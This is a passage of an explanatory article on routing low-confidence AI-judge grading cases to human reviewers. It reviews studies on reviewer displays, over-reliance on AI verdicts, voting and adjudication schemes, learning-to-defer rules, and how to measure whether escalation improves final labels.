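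Showing a verdict with reasons helped more than any other option when the AI was right, raising accuracy on those sentences by about 15 points. Where the AI was wrong, it lowered accuracy by about 16 points. At those rates, the display helps overall only if the judge is right on more than about 53% of the escalated cases. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so the display produced a small overall gain, which Jain and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance.

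They found significant over-reliance in three displays, which showed the verdict with the confidence score, with the evidence and reasoning, or with all of these. Showing the verdict alone also lowered accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, but not significantly. It may be less harmful, or the groups may have been too small to tell.

People relied too much on the AI's verdict even when its confidence score was low. All 280 of these sentences had a score of 62% or less, which the screen would have labelled "low". The tool also warned raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading.

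Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were still much less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong than those who worked alone.

On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the fuller displays did better than evidence alone, which is another reason to test a display on escalated cases.

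Showing reviewers two opposed arguments should give them the best case for each answer and no single answer to copy. In this test, raters saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They did not over-rely on either, but the arguments also didn't help them when the AI's own verdict was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest display. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so a better version might help more.

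Still, the candidate answers in the study by Shi and colleagues showed that contrasting arguments don't reliably protect reviewers. Earlier research on debate, reviewed by Jain and colleagues, found benefits mainly when the AI had information that the person judging did not. A reviewer who can see both replies usually has most of the information the AI judge has, except perhaps what it found by searching.

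### What changes with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions with raters who had become more practised at fact-checking, with about 471 people in each condition. Without help, these raters were 74.1% accurate on the low-confidence sentences, slightly better than the first groups had been with evidence.

Evidence made no significant difference to these raters' accuracy. The full output, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered it to 70.0%, but the same output without the confidence score had no significant effect. Perhaps the raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's sources added little, while its mistaken verdicts could still mislead them.

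This was not a controlled test of practice, because people could take part in more than one condition, some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and the less able raters may have stopped coming back. But reviewers on a live queue do the same task every week, so they will soon resemble the later raters more than the earlier ones. A trial on new recruits may therefore overstate how much evidence helps.

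In the first wave, every display also slowed raters compared with those who worked without help, and search results alone slowed them most. If experienced reviewers are no more accurate with evidence, a team can put the evidence behind a button for those who want it.

### Answering before seeing the verdict

Reviewers can also record an answer before they see the AI judge's verdict, and then revise it if they change their minds. This makes them think about the case before the verdict can anchor them.

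In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this as one of three ways to make people think before accepting AI advice. Another made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it. After exclusions, the study had 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

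| Right ingredient chosen | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion delayed, on request or after an answer | 27% | 57% |

As a group, the three methods recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost when they saw a wrong suggestion immediately. But overall accuracy was about the same with or without these methods, so people must also have made less use of correct suggestions. The researchers report the three methods as a group and found no significant differences among them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from answering first.

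*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) isolated the effect of having reviewers answer before they see the AI's assessment. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment immediately, and eight saw it only after recording their own. The researchers deliberately included many images on which other radiologists had disagreed, so the experiment was closer to an escalation queue than most such experiments.

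The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. Their final accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for those who saw the AI's answer at once. On the findings that radiologists were least likely to dispute, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Taken at face value, these differences imply that showing the AI's answer at once would improve accuracy only if the AI were right more than two thirds of the time. With so few radiologists, the differences are too uncertain to base a policy on, but they show the same trade-off as the meal experiment.

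Answering first didn't noticeably slow the radiologists down, but it did seem to annoy them, because going back to a finished case feels like extra work. They called the AI useful on 17% of images, against 36% in the other group, and gave it much lower ratings for speeding up their work.

However, reviewers don't always stick to a judgement they made before seeing the AI's. In a more recent experiment, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples both independently and with AI advice (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026). On average, their estimates with advice fell about halfway between their independent estimates and the AI's, whether or not moving towards the AI made them more accurate. They moved further towards the AI under time pressure. Adjusting a percentage may be easier than reversing a yes or no, in which case reviewers who score replies from 1 to 10 would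 move further towards the AI's judgement than those who choose between A and B.

The clearest advantage of having reviewers answer before they see the AI judge's verdict is that the team can compare their blind and final answers to check whether the verdict helped. Suppose reviewers change 20 of 400 answers after seeing the verdict, 12 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. Accuracy has then risen by one percentage point. Experts need to label only those 20 cases to measure the change, because unchanged answers don't affect it. The experts should not know which answer came first.

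### A default display

For pairwise comparisons, a reasonable default is to show reviewers the question, the two replies in random order, any evidence the AI judge collected and a short deferral message. The message can say that the judge did not decide the case and that this is no reason to prefer either reply. This default leaves out the judge's verdict, reasoning and confidence score. The form needs a "can't tell" option as well as the option for faulty cases.

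Some parts of this default have stronger support than others. The case for hiding the verdict is fairly strong, because several experiments with different tasks found that people correct fewer of an AI's mistakes when they can see its answer. The case for the evidence display rests mainly on one result from one fact-checking task, and the case for the deferral message rests mainly on results from 80 photographs. Both are easy to remove if they don't help.

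It is better to try revealing the verdict afterwards on a random sample of cases than to do it routinely. The team can extend the trial if the changed answers are mostly improvements. If reviewers do much better when they see the verdict, the judge may be more accurate than they are on those cases, and the team should consider escalating fewer of them.

The team needs to keep a random share of escalated cases on a blank screen so that it can notice when the display is failing. Small benefits will be hard to confirm this way. With one answer per case, an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gain from evidence requires about 900 cases in each group, and the same chance of detecting the 3.5-point gain from a deferral message requires about 3,100. Serious harm is easier to detect. If reviewer accuracy on cases with a wrong verdict fell from 61.5% to 45%, detecting the fall would take about 140 such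 cases in each group. That means about 350 escalated cases in each group if the judge is right on 60.5% of them.

If reviewers who see evidence side with a wrong verdict more often than reviewers who see none, even though the verdict is hidden from both groups, the evidence is revealing the verdict. This is most likely because the judge quotes only one side. The team could require a quotation for each reply, or show only material that the judge didn't select, such as test results.

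Another sign to watch for is a drop in the number of reviewers who say they can't tell. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice reduced the share of such answers by about 16 percentage points and accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Higher stakes did not significantly change either effect. Fewer "can't tell" answers would be an improvement if the evidence had settled those cases, so the team should check whether accuracy also rose.

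The team should also count missed faults and wrong rejections separately. On a safety rubric, reviewers could miss more unsafe replies but wrongly reject fewer safe ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. If the missed faults are mostly on items where the judge deferred, reviewers are probably treating a deferral as if the judge had found no fault, as some of the clinicians may have done.

The comparison with the blank screen needs repeating every few months, with results separated for new and experienced reviewers. If experienced reviewers do just as well without the evidence, they can skip it, though new reviewers may still need it.

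## Choosing reviewers and combining their answers

Even with a good display, a single reviewer will get many escalated cases wrong. The practised raters in the Google DeepMind study still misjudged about a quarter of the low-confidence sentences. The usual remedy is to ask several people and record the majority label, but voting makes the results worse on some cases.

### When a majority helps

Suppose five reviewers answer a case with two options, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority label is right if at least three of them are:

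$$P_5 = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If $p$ is 62.5% on every case, the majority label is right about 72% of the time. If reviewers are instead 80% accurate on half of the cases and 45% accurate on the other half, their average accuracy is still 62.5%, but the majority label is right only about 67% of the time. Voting raises accuracy on cases where reviewers are right more than half the time and lowers it on cases where they are right less than half the time.

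| Reviewers per case | Every case at 62.5% | Half at 80% | Half at 45% | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 80% | 45% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 68% | 90% | 43% | 66% |
| 5 | 72% | 94% | 41% | 67% |
| 9 | 78% | 98% | 38% | 68% |

Adding reviewers beyond about nine makes the majority label less accurate on the mixed queue. With 101 reviewers per case, it would be right on about 58% of cases. With even more, the figure would approach 50%, because the majority would be right on every case in the easy half and wrong on every case in the hard half.

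An escalation queue probably contains a larger share of cases that reviewers get right only 45% of the time than the full pool does, since whatever confused the judge can mislead most people too. A team can't detect this from agreement rates. Two reviewers would agree on 59% of the mixed queue and 53% of the uniform one, so the queue where voting helps less would look more reliable. To measure how much voting helps, a team has to compare individual and majority accuracy on escalated cases that have reference labels.

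Jain and colleagues made this comparison on their 280 low-confidence sentences, with raters who saw evidence but no verdict. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority label, from about six ratings per sentence, was right 84.5% of the time. Practice can't explain the gain, because both figures come from the same people's ratings. The majority label of five independent raters, each 75% accurate on every sentence, would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests the raters shared some mistakes or found some sentences much harder than others.

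The gain was smaller in a later round with about 3.6 ratings per sentence. Using the majority label instead of one person's rating raised the accuracy of the final labels from 89.7% to 90.3% across all 1,918 sentences. People rated only 280 of these sentences, so the gain on those was about 4 percentage points.

Raters in the six-rating round completed about 15 sentences an hour, so each majority label took about 25 minutes of paid time. A cheaper method is to collect two answers and ask a third person only if they differ. With two options, this gives the same label as asking three people every time, because a third vote can't change the majority when the first two match. If reviewers agree on 63% of escalated cases, the team needs an average of 2.37 answers per case instead of 3.

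### General raters and specialists

On cases that most general reviewers get wrong, such as the expert-level academic questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, the team needs better reviewers rather than more reviewers. Even where general reviewers do better than chance, the team would need seven independent reviewers with 65% accuracy to match one specialist with 80% accuracy.

Specialists are not always much better than generalists. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three general ophthalmologists and three retina specialists independently graded the same 1,813 photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The table shows how many of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse damage they identified.

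| | Each doctor alone | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| General ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Retina specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% | 88.1% |

Two of the three specialists did no better than the general ophthalmologists. The general ophthalmologists' majority answer identified more damage than any single specialist did, but it also gave false alarms on 1.9% of the photographs without damage, compared with less than 1% for each specialist.

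Adding the ophthalmologists' votes to the specialists' seems to have made the result worse. The majority of all six doctors identified 84.8% of the damaged eyes, compared with 88.1% for the specialists alone. The way the researchers broke ties may explain some of the difference.

The study's reference label was the grade the same three specialists agreed on after discussion, which favours them. That makes the ophthalmologists' majority look more impressive and the result for all six look less impressive. The photographs were also ordinary screening images, not ones chosen because they were difficult for an AI. A general ophthalmologist is much closer in expertise to a retina specialist than a paid online rater is to a lawyer or a chemist.

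A team should therefore test both groups on the same escalated cases, using reference answers from a separate panel. Specialists are most likely to be worth their cost when reviewers lack knowledge. They may help little when the rules are vague, since the specialists in Nakamura and colleagues' study disagreed on difficult texts about as often as the original coders did.

It is easier to justify sending legal cases to lawyers than to predict which individual reviewer will get a case right. Raman and Yee (2021), in *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, adjusted a model to predict which images a particular person would label correctly. This worked for some simulated experts, who labelled certain types of image perfectly and guessed on the rest. It brought no consistent improvement for 11 real annotators, with 100 labelled images per annotator used to adjust the model.

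In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) reported good results from far fewer examples per expert, but their ten experts were also simulated. In two of the three tests, each expert was always right on eight of ten categories and always wrong on the other two, a much sharper division than real reviewers show.

### Settling a split

When reviewers disagree, a team can collect more votes, send the case to a senior adjudicator, ask the reviewers to discuss it, or record it as unresolved.

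An adjudicator can be a better use of money than more votes. Suppose two general reviewers, each right with probability $p$, answer every case in the mixed queue, and a specialist decides the cases on which they differ. If the specialist is right on a share $s$ of those, the accuracy on cases of each kind is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)s$$

If $s$ is 85%, the labels are right on 77% of the whole queue, compared with 67% for five general votes. The specialist sees only 41% of the cases and needs to be right on 62% of those disputed cases to match the five votes. Disputed cases are harder than average, so the team should measure $s$ on them rather than on the specialist's ordinary work.

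Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on how to settle disagreements between reviewers, because later diagnoses reveal some of the mistakes. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in Norway's screening programme. Two radiologists score each mammogram independently. If either finds anything suspicious, they discuss whether to call the woman back for more tests, and consult a third radiologist if they can't agree.

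On about 35,800 mammograms, only one of the two radiologists saw something suspicious. After discussion, they called back 8,810 of these women, 697 of whom had cancer. They did not call back the other 27,008. Of these, 97 were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening and 243 more at that screening, though some of these cancers may not have been visible earlier.

Requiring both radiologists to suspect cancer would have missed those 697 cancers, 23% of all the cancers the screening found. Calling back every disputed case would have recalled four times as many women from this group as discussion did. Discussion avoided most of the missed cancers and most of the extra recalls. But women whom the radiologists cleared after discussion still had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer diagnosis before the next screening, compared with women whom both radiologists had cleared at once. Teams should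 therefore keep a record that a case was disputed even after they settle it.

In a similar study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 human readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a sample of 50,000 women. They corrected some of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer was only found later. An adjudicator who settles disputes between an AI judge and a reviewer could also overrule the judge both when it is wrong and when it is right, so the team should count the two separately.

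Discussion can also help when one reviewer has noticed something the others missed. In the study by Krause and colleagues, retina specialists discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached consensus. They changed 113 of the 1,813 majority grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade. This added 25 photographs to the group with moderate or worse damage, and the majority had graded 22 of these 25 as showing no damage.

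Discussion can correct some very simple mistakes. When the general ophthalmologists' majority differed from the specialists' consensus, the most common reasons were the ophthalmologists missing a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (36%) and confusion over a mark such as dust on the lens (20%). The discussions also revealed that some specialists had been applying a different distance rule for another eye condition, which voting would not have uncovered. However, no independent reference shows how often the consensus itself was wrong.

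Reviewers don't have to meet in person to do this. *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues, 2019) compared in-person panels of retina specialists with panels that used an online tool. The remote panels' grades closely matched the in-person ones, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. These kappas measure agreement between the two procedures, so they don't show that either was accurate. Panels that also had a rubric based on specific image features reached agreement in fewer rounds.

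### What the adjudicator should see

Reviewers who discuss a case learn each other's answers, but a separate adjudicator can decide without seeing them. In a study of 33 English breast screening centres, described by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 11 centres sent disputed mammograms to a third reader and 22 used a consensus process. Twelve centres hid the first reader's decision from the second, while radiologists at the others could look up earlier readings.

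In that study, calling back every woman flagged by either reader would have produced a recall rate of 6.19%, and arbitration reduced it to 4.08%, according to Diagnostic Imaging. These figures combine centres with different rules, so they can't show whether hiding the earlier answers helps the adjudicator.

The evidence is clearer for hiding the first answer from the second reviewer. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who could see the first reader's decision copied some of the decisions to call women back. Those cases looked like agreements and skipped arbitration. If the second reviewer of an escalated case can see the first reviewer's answer, some of the cases that most need adjudication may never reach the adjudicator.

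In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists graded each image up to three times, and if they still disagreed, a separate senior specialist adjudicated independently. But an adjudicator who never sees the reviewers' reasons may miss a small detail that one of them caught. A sensible compromise is for the adjudicator to record a blind answer, then read the reviewers' answers and reasons, and revise if they point to something new.

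Some disagreements don't need this much attention. The same study ignored disagreements between no damage and mild damage so that specialists could focus on disease that needed a referral. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, two raters discuss a score only if their ratings differ by at least two points. They share their written reasons, then record a final score with an explanation. The final score can be one that neither gave originally.

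Some cases should stay unresolved. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) sent disagreements about patients' records to a senior haematologist and excluded the questions that the haematologist also declined to answer. If both original annotators had abstained, it excluded the question without sending it to the haematologist. Excluding these questions keeps guesses out of the reference labels but probably makes the remaining set easier. A team should report how many cases it leaves unresolved and shouldn't count them as correct.

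Adjudication also can't fix a mistake that all the reviewers share, because nobody flags the case. In the worked example with two reviewers and a specialist, both reviewers give the same wrong answer on 17% of the queue, and these cases account for almost three quarters of the remaining errors. In the Norwegian study, both radiologists had cleared 735 of the 911 women who were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, although many of those cancers were probably not visible at the time. The adjudicator should therefore also receive a random sample of cases on which the reviewers agreed, without being told which cases those are.

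### Workload and case mix

Escalation leaves people with fewer cases, but each one may take longer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that replacing one of two human readers with AI would cut ordinary readings by 46.4% and total reader time by 32.1%, but increase arbitration readings by 60.3%. The totals imply that the study counted each arbitration as five ordinary readings. If so, arbitration would grow from 13% to 32% of reader time. A team that sets quotas based on how long ordinary cases take could badly underestimate the work in an escalation queue.

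Paying for accuracy may make reviewers more careful. Among the unaided raters in the study by Jain and colleagues, those offered an accuracy bonus were right on 67.1% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with about 61.4% of those not offered one. That difference was barely significant, and there was no significant change in accuracy across all the low-confidence sentences. The bonus also seemed to slow people down. A bonus is cheap to try, but these results don't justify expecting much from it.

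The study provides little evidence about fatigue because the analysis used only each person's first 28 or 42 ratings in a round, roughly one to three hours of work at the raters' speeds. Someone on their 80th difficult case of the day may do worse. A team can check this by placing cases with known answers at random points in each shift and comparing accuracy early and late. If accuracy falls, the team has a reason to shorten shifts and can measure again afterwards.

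Reviewers who see only escalated cases also get an unusual mix of labels. In the Norwegian data, about 0.6% of all screened women had cancer, compared with 6% of those whose mammograms reached discussion. Martiniussen and colleagues did not test whether seeing cancer more often changes how radiologists judge a case. A team using an AI judge can test for a similar effect by giving the same ordinary cases to reviewers who normally see only escalated cases and to reviewers who see a mixture, then comparing how often each group wrongly passes or fails an answer.

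The team should mix ordinary cases into the queue to measure baseline accuracy, but a few of them won't restore the usual mix of labels. If 50% of escalated answers and 90% of ordinary ones should pass, a queue with one ordinary case in five has a pass rate of only 58%. Rotating reviewers between the escalation queue and ordinary grading work may be a more practical solution.

A team could reasonably start by making 15% of the queue ordinary cases and another 10% known-answer cases, then adjust these shares once it knows how precise its measurements need to be. A deferral message would be false on an ordinary case, so the team should hide it throughout any mixed batch it uses to measure accuracy.

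Known-answer cases can also give reviewers feedback, which they otherwise rarely get on escalated cases. After answering, the reviewer sees the reference label and a short explanation from the expert who settled the case. The team should keep a separate set of known-answer cases for measuring accuracy and never reveal those answers, because reviewers may remember them or pass them on.

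## Testing whether escalation improves the final labels

Even if a team recruits capable reviewers, shows them useful evidence and settles their disagreements carefully, its final labels may be no better than the AI judge's verdicts. To find out whether they are better, the team needs to know what the labels would have been without the reviewers.

### The gain over the judge alone

Reviewers can only change the labels of escalated cases. On the rest, the final label is the judge's verdict either way. Let $J$ be the judge's accuracy on the full pool and $J_{esc}$ its accuracy on the escalated cases, counting the verdicts that the system set aside. Then $J = q \cdot A_{kept} + (1 - q) \cdot J_{esc}$. Subtracting this from the formula for the final labels cancels the kept cases and leaves

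$$A_{final} = J + (1 - q)\,(A_{reviewers} - J_{esc})$$

The gain is the escalation rate times the reviewers' lead over the judge on the same escalated cases.

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, the judge's confidence was at or below the threshold on 280 of 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. People were right on 71.3% of these and the judge on 60.5%, a difference of 10.8 percentage points. The judge was right on 87.7% of the full pool, so the formula gives an accuracy with escalation of $87.7 + 0.146 \times 10.8$, or 89.3%. Jain and colleagues report the same figure. Comparing the reviewers' 71.3% on escalated sentences with the judge's 87.7% on the full pool would wrongly suggest that the reviewers made the labels worse.

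| Reviewer accuracy on the 280 sentences | Accuracy of the final labels |
|---|---|
| No reviewers (the judge's own 60.5%) | 87.7% |
| 71.3%, measured without AI help | 89.3% |
| 80.6%, the same people's accuracy on all sentences | 90.6% |
| 84.5%, measured with evidence on screen | 91.2% |
| 100% | 93.5% |

A team that used its reviewers' accuracy on the full pool would expect a gain of 2.9 points instead of 1.6. With the full-pool accuracy of 84.7% from the paper's appendix, the prediction would be 91.2%. A team that assumed perfect reviewers would expect a gain of 5.8 points.

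The judge's confidence score contributed a lot to the gain. Replacing the judge's verdicts on 280 random sentences with people's answers would have lowered accuracy to about 86.7%, because people were less accurate than the judge overall.

The gain of about 30 correct labels was also expensive. With five or six ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour, each additional correct label took roughly two hours of paid work.

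It is less clear how much of the 1.6-point gain would carry over to new data. The gain was statistically significant, but it depends on a threshold chosen on the same sentences, which Jain and colleagues call a key limitation. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the judge alone, so the improvement wasn't limited to one lucky value. The same threshold worked with ratings from a later round, but those ratings were of the same sentences, so they can't show how well it would work on others.

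The first experiment also reused ratings from people who had worked through all 1,918 sentences, so it didn't test reviewers on a live queue of doubtful ones.

Jain and colleagues report a final accuracy of 91.3% when reviewers had evidence on screen. The formula gives 91.2%, and the difference is due to rounding. Some of the improvement over 89.3% probably came from practice. In the later round, when every group had practice, the final labels were 90.5% accurate with evidence and 90.3% without. Showing reviewers the judge's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 88.9%.

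### Mistakes the judge never escalates

Even perfect reviewers would have left 6.5% of the final labels wrong in the fact-checking study. The judge made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were on low-confidence sentences, which went to reviewers. The other 125 became final labels unchecked. The confidence threshold escalated 47% of the judge's wrong verdicts and 10% of its correct ones.

A higher threshold catches more mistakes, but it also escalates more cases that the judge labels better than the reviewers do. The gain disappeared at a threshold of about 0.74. At that threshold the queue would have held around 600 sentences, and the 300 or so added after the first 280 must have cancelled the 30 correct labels gained on those 280. So people were probably about 10 points less accurate than the judge on the added sentences. A team choosing a threshold should look at the cases that raising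 it would add, because reviewers can still beat the judge on average over the whole queue while doing worse than it on the newest cases.

The mistakes that a judge doesn't escalate may also be among the more serious. Shi and colleagues tried several ways of choosing between a model's answer and one from three people working without AI help. On three datasets about unsafe actions and deception, three of the methods missed the same cases, about 59% of those where people could have corrected the model. On the other five datasets, that share was 3% to 4%.

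One reason is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Shi and colleagues asked each model for five answers and used the agreement among them as its confidence. On unsafe plans for a household robot, Claude Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer five times while all three people gave the right one. The model and the people then tied at full confidence, and the rule settled ties in favour of the model, so it discarded 39 human corrections.

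### Escalating where reviewers beat the judge

A judge's uncertainty is not enough to justify escalation if reviewers are even less accurate on the same cases.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) builds on this point with a method called learning to defer. In an older method, rejection learning, a model incurs a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, so it passes on the cases where its expected error exceeds the penalty. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with the error of the person who would decide the case. Madras and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent if that person's error is the same on every case, for example because the person is always right. So a confidence threshold is a good rule when reviewers are equally accurate on every case, which is rare.

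The paper's example is a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper's experiments used simulated decision makers, so they don't show how well a model can learn the weaknesses of real people.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best possible rule. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the judge's verdict on case $x$ is right, and $a(x)$ the probability that a reviewer is right. The rule is to escalate when

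$$a(x) \ge p(x)$$

If a review has a cost, the team subtracts it from $a(x)$ first. The table shows how this rule can differ from a threshold.

| Kind of case | Judge right | Reviewers right | Change per 100 cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate chemistry | 55% | 45% | −10 labels |
| Jokes that depend on local culture | 65% | 80% | +15 labels |
| Temperature conversions | 97% | 95% | −2 labels |

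With a well-calibrated confidence score and a 60% threshold, the judge would wrongly escalate the chemistry cases and wrongly keep the jokes.

To learn such a rule from data, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Let $s_k(x)$ be the share of its confidence that the model puts on option $k$, $y$ the right answer and $m$ the expert's answer. Training minimises the average of

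$$-\log s_y(x) - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log s_{defer}(x)$$

The first term rewards the model for putting confidence on the right answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on examples that the reviewer got right. Suppose A is the better reply with probability 55% and B with probability 45%, and reviewers are right on 70% of cases like this one. The ideal model divides its confidence in proportion to these three numbers, giving 32% to A, 26% to B and 41% to deferring, so it defers.

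Most teams can't retrain a commercial model that they use as a judge, but they can train a small model to estimate $a(x)$ and compare that with the judge's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this loses some accuracy if the main model could have specialised in the cases that people find hard. A fixed judge can't specialise anyway, so the main problem is getting good estimates. If reviewers only ever see escalated cases, the team has no data on $a(x)$ for the cases that aren't escalated, which include the jokes in the table.

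Predicting where real people will do better than AI has proved difficult. Shi and colleagues trained a model on 794 questions with known human and AI results, with the AI answers coming from an open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The trained model chose people's answers 95.8% of the time. When it chose the AI's answer instead, the AI was right and people were wrong in 36 cases, and the reverse was true in 23. This produced 13 more right answers than always using people, out of about 3,150.

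Shi and colleagues also wrote rules about what people do better than AI, based on the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, and gave them to another language model to choose between people and AI. Following its choices scored about one point lower on average than using the AI alone, a difference well within chance. The rules were hard to apply consistently. One favoured people for "mechanical execution" and another favoured AI for formal reasoning. When the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, the model changed its decision on 20 of 54 logic puzzles, and in its explanations it moved the same puzzles from one category to the other.

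Even a perfect choice between the judge's label and the reviewer's can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is right. The model has only one of these facts and the expert has only the other, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them does better. A model that receives the expert's fact as an input is always right.

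An AI judge could use this idea by asking a reviewer a narrow question, such as whether a law cited in a reply is still in force, and then finishing the grading itself. Pugnana and colleagues prove that a team with a limited review budget does best by asking about the cases where the reviewer's input should reduce the expected error most, which are not necessarily the cases with the lowest confidence.

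### A wider test with smaller gains

Shi and colleagues tested escalation on many more tasks than the fact-checking study did. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and the unaided committees were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. A rule that always picked the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

The real rules fell far short of this. Shi and colleagues evaluated 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence score, a way of rescaling the score and a pairing of people with a model. For each configuration, they picked the rule that did best on the test items. On average, even these rules scored 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate on that dataset.

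This comparison is stricter than the fact-checking study's, which found a 1.6-point gain over the judge alone on one pool. In half of the 260 configurations, the people had also seen AI output before answering. When Shi and colleagues pooled all the test items and used answers that people gave without AI help, some rules did beat the AI alone.

| Accuracy on 3,163 test items | With Sonnet | With Gemini |
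|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| People alone | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| People, if the AI's confidence is below a threshold | 67.8% | 65.1% |
| Whichever side is more confident | 67.9% | 65.7% |
| A right answer whenever either side has one | 79.1% | 78.1% |

The largest gain in these comparisons was about 0.9 points, which is small but statistically significant. So the two studies' findings are closer than they appear from the headline figures.

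It is still useful to compare the combined process with people alone as well as with the judge alone. On the household-robot plans, using the answer from whichever was more confident, Sonnet or the people, raised accuracy from Sonnet's 78.3% to 79.3%, but people alone scored 84.7%. A team that compared its process only with the judge would have reported a one-point gain on a task where it should have used people for everything.

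These small net gains also hide many individual changes. With Gemini, the rule that picked the more confident side made 86 corrections, but accuracy rose by only about 28 items. It must therefore have replaced nearly 60 correct answers with wrong ones. In terms of such counts,

$$A_{final} = J + \frac{\text{corrections} - \text{harmful overrides}}{\text{all cases}}$$

where a harmful override is a correct verdict that a reviewer replaces with a wrong answer. This is the same formula as before, but it shows why catching more of the judge's mistakes doesn't guarantee better labels.

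### Why the gains differ

The confidence score separated correct from incorrect verdicts better in the fact-checking study, where the judge was right on about 92% of the sentences above the threshold and 60.5% of those below it. Each score there came from about 33 usable outputs, while most of the scores in the table above come from five answers and so can take only a few different values.

Shi and colleagues also fitted each threshold to items from several datasets combined. After rescaling, a model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 4 to 9 percentage points across the pooled datasets, but by 14 to 18 points within a dataset. For example, a model that is 70% confident could be right 70% of the time on average, but 85% of the time on one task and 55% on another. Using the threshold fitted for Gemini, the researchers took people's answers for only 54 of the 3,163 items and made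 15 of the 418 possible corrections. A team whose queue covers several tasks should check whether one threshold suits every task.

The choice of tasks probably mattered too. The fact-checking sentences came from ordinary use of a chatbot, and most were easy for the judge. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks with room for improvement, so they left out datasets on which a model scored 70% or more in an initial test. Their whole collection therefore resembles a set of escalated cases, with fewer easy ones for the AI to label itself.

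Low confidence also didn't always mean that people would do better than the AI. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, and people disagreed with it, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times on a test of cultural knowledge. On a set of reasoning puzzles, people were right only 11 times and Sonnet 17 times, so low confidence wasn't a reason to ask people about those.

Reviewers' skill affects the result in the same way. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people did worse than the AI on its least confident questions. Letting people decide those questions, about 13% of the test set, would have lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points. Escalation may also help little when the reviewers themselves are uncertain. One rule that Shi and colleagues fitted for Sonnet used people's answers on 83 additional items where all three people had answered differently. This corrected 17 mistakes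 and introduced 16.

Finally, people and models were often wrong on the same items. Committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. If their mistakes had been independent, the committees could have corrected $0.625 \times 0.347$, or 21.7% of all items, instead of the actual 12.7%. The fact-checkers' mistakes seem to have overlapped less with the judge's, at least on the low-confidence sentences, where the fact-checkers did only about 10 points worse when the judge was wrong. But the studies differ in all of these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most.

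Small or negative results are common in earlier research. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. It also found that people can add less when the AI is more accurate than they are. A team therefore has good reason to test its own process before assuming that it helps.

### Auditing a live process

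An audit needs cases from both sides of the threshold. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the threshold, the reviewers' display and the voting rule, using cases that will not be in the audit.
2. Draw one random sample of kept cases and another of escalated cases from the same weeks.
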